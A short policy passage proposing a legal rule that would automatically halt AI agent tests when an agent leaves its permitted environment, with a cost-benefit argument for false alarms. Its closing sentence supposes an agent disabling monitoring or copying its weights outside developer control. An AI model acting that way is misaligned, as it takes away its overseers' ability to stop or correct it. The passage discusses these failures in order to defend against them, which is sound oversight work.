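The most useful legal rule for such cases would therefore take effect before anyone makes a report. It could require developers to stop a test automatically if an agent leaves its permitted environment, and to inform the authority afterwards. Evaluators could check that the automatic stop works before each dangerous test. Research on shutting down AI systems, the subject of an executive order in California, could make such stops more reliable.

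Automatic stops would sometimes interrupt harmless experiments, but the company could usually restart them the same day. If a false alarm cost $1 million in lost work, and a stop would prevent half of a possible $100 million in damage, the stop would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage was above 2%. Officials can set the trigger in advance, so they don't have to estimate that chance during the emergency. The rule would fail if the agent disabled the monitoring first, or if it had already copied its weights to a computer outside the developer's control.
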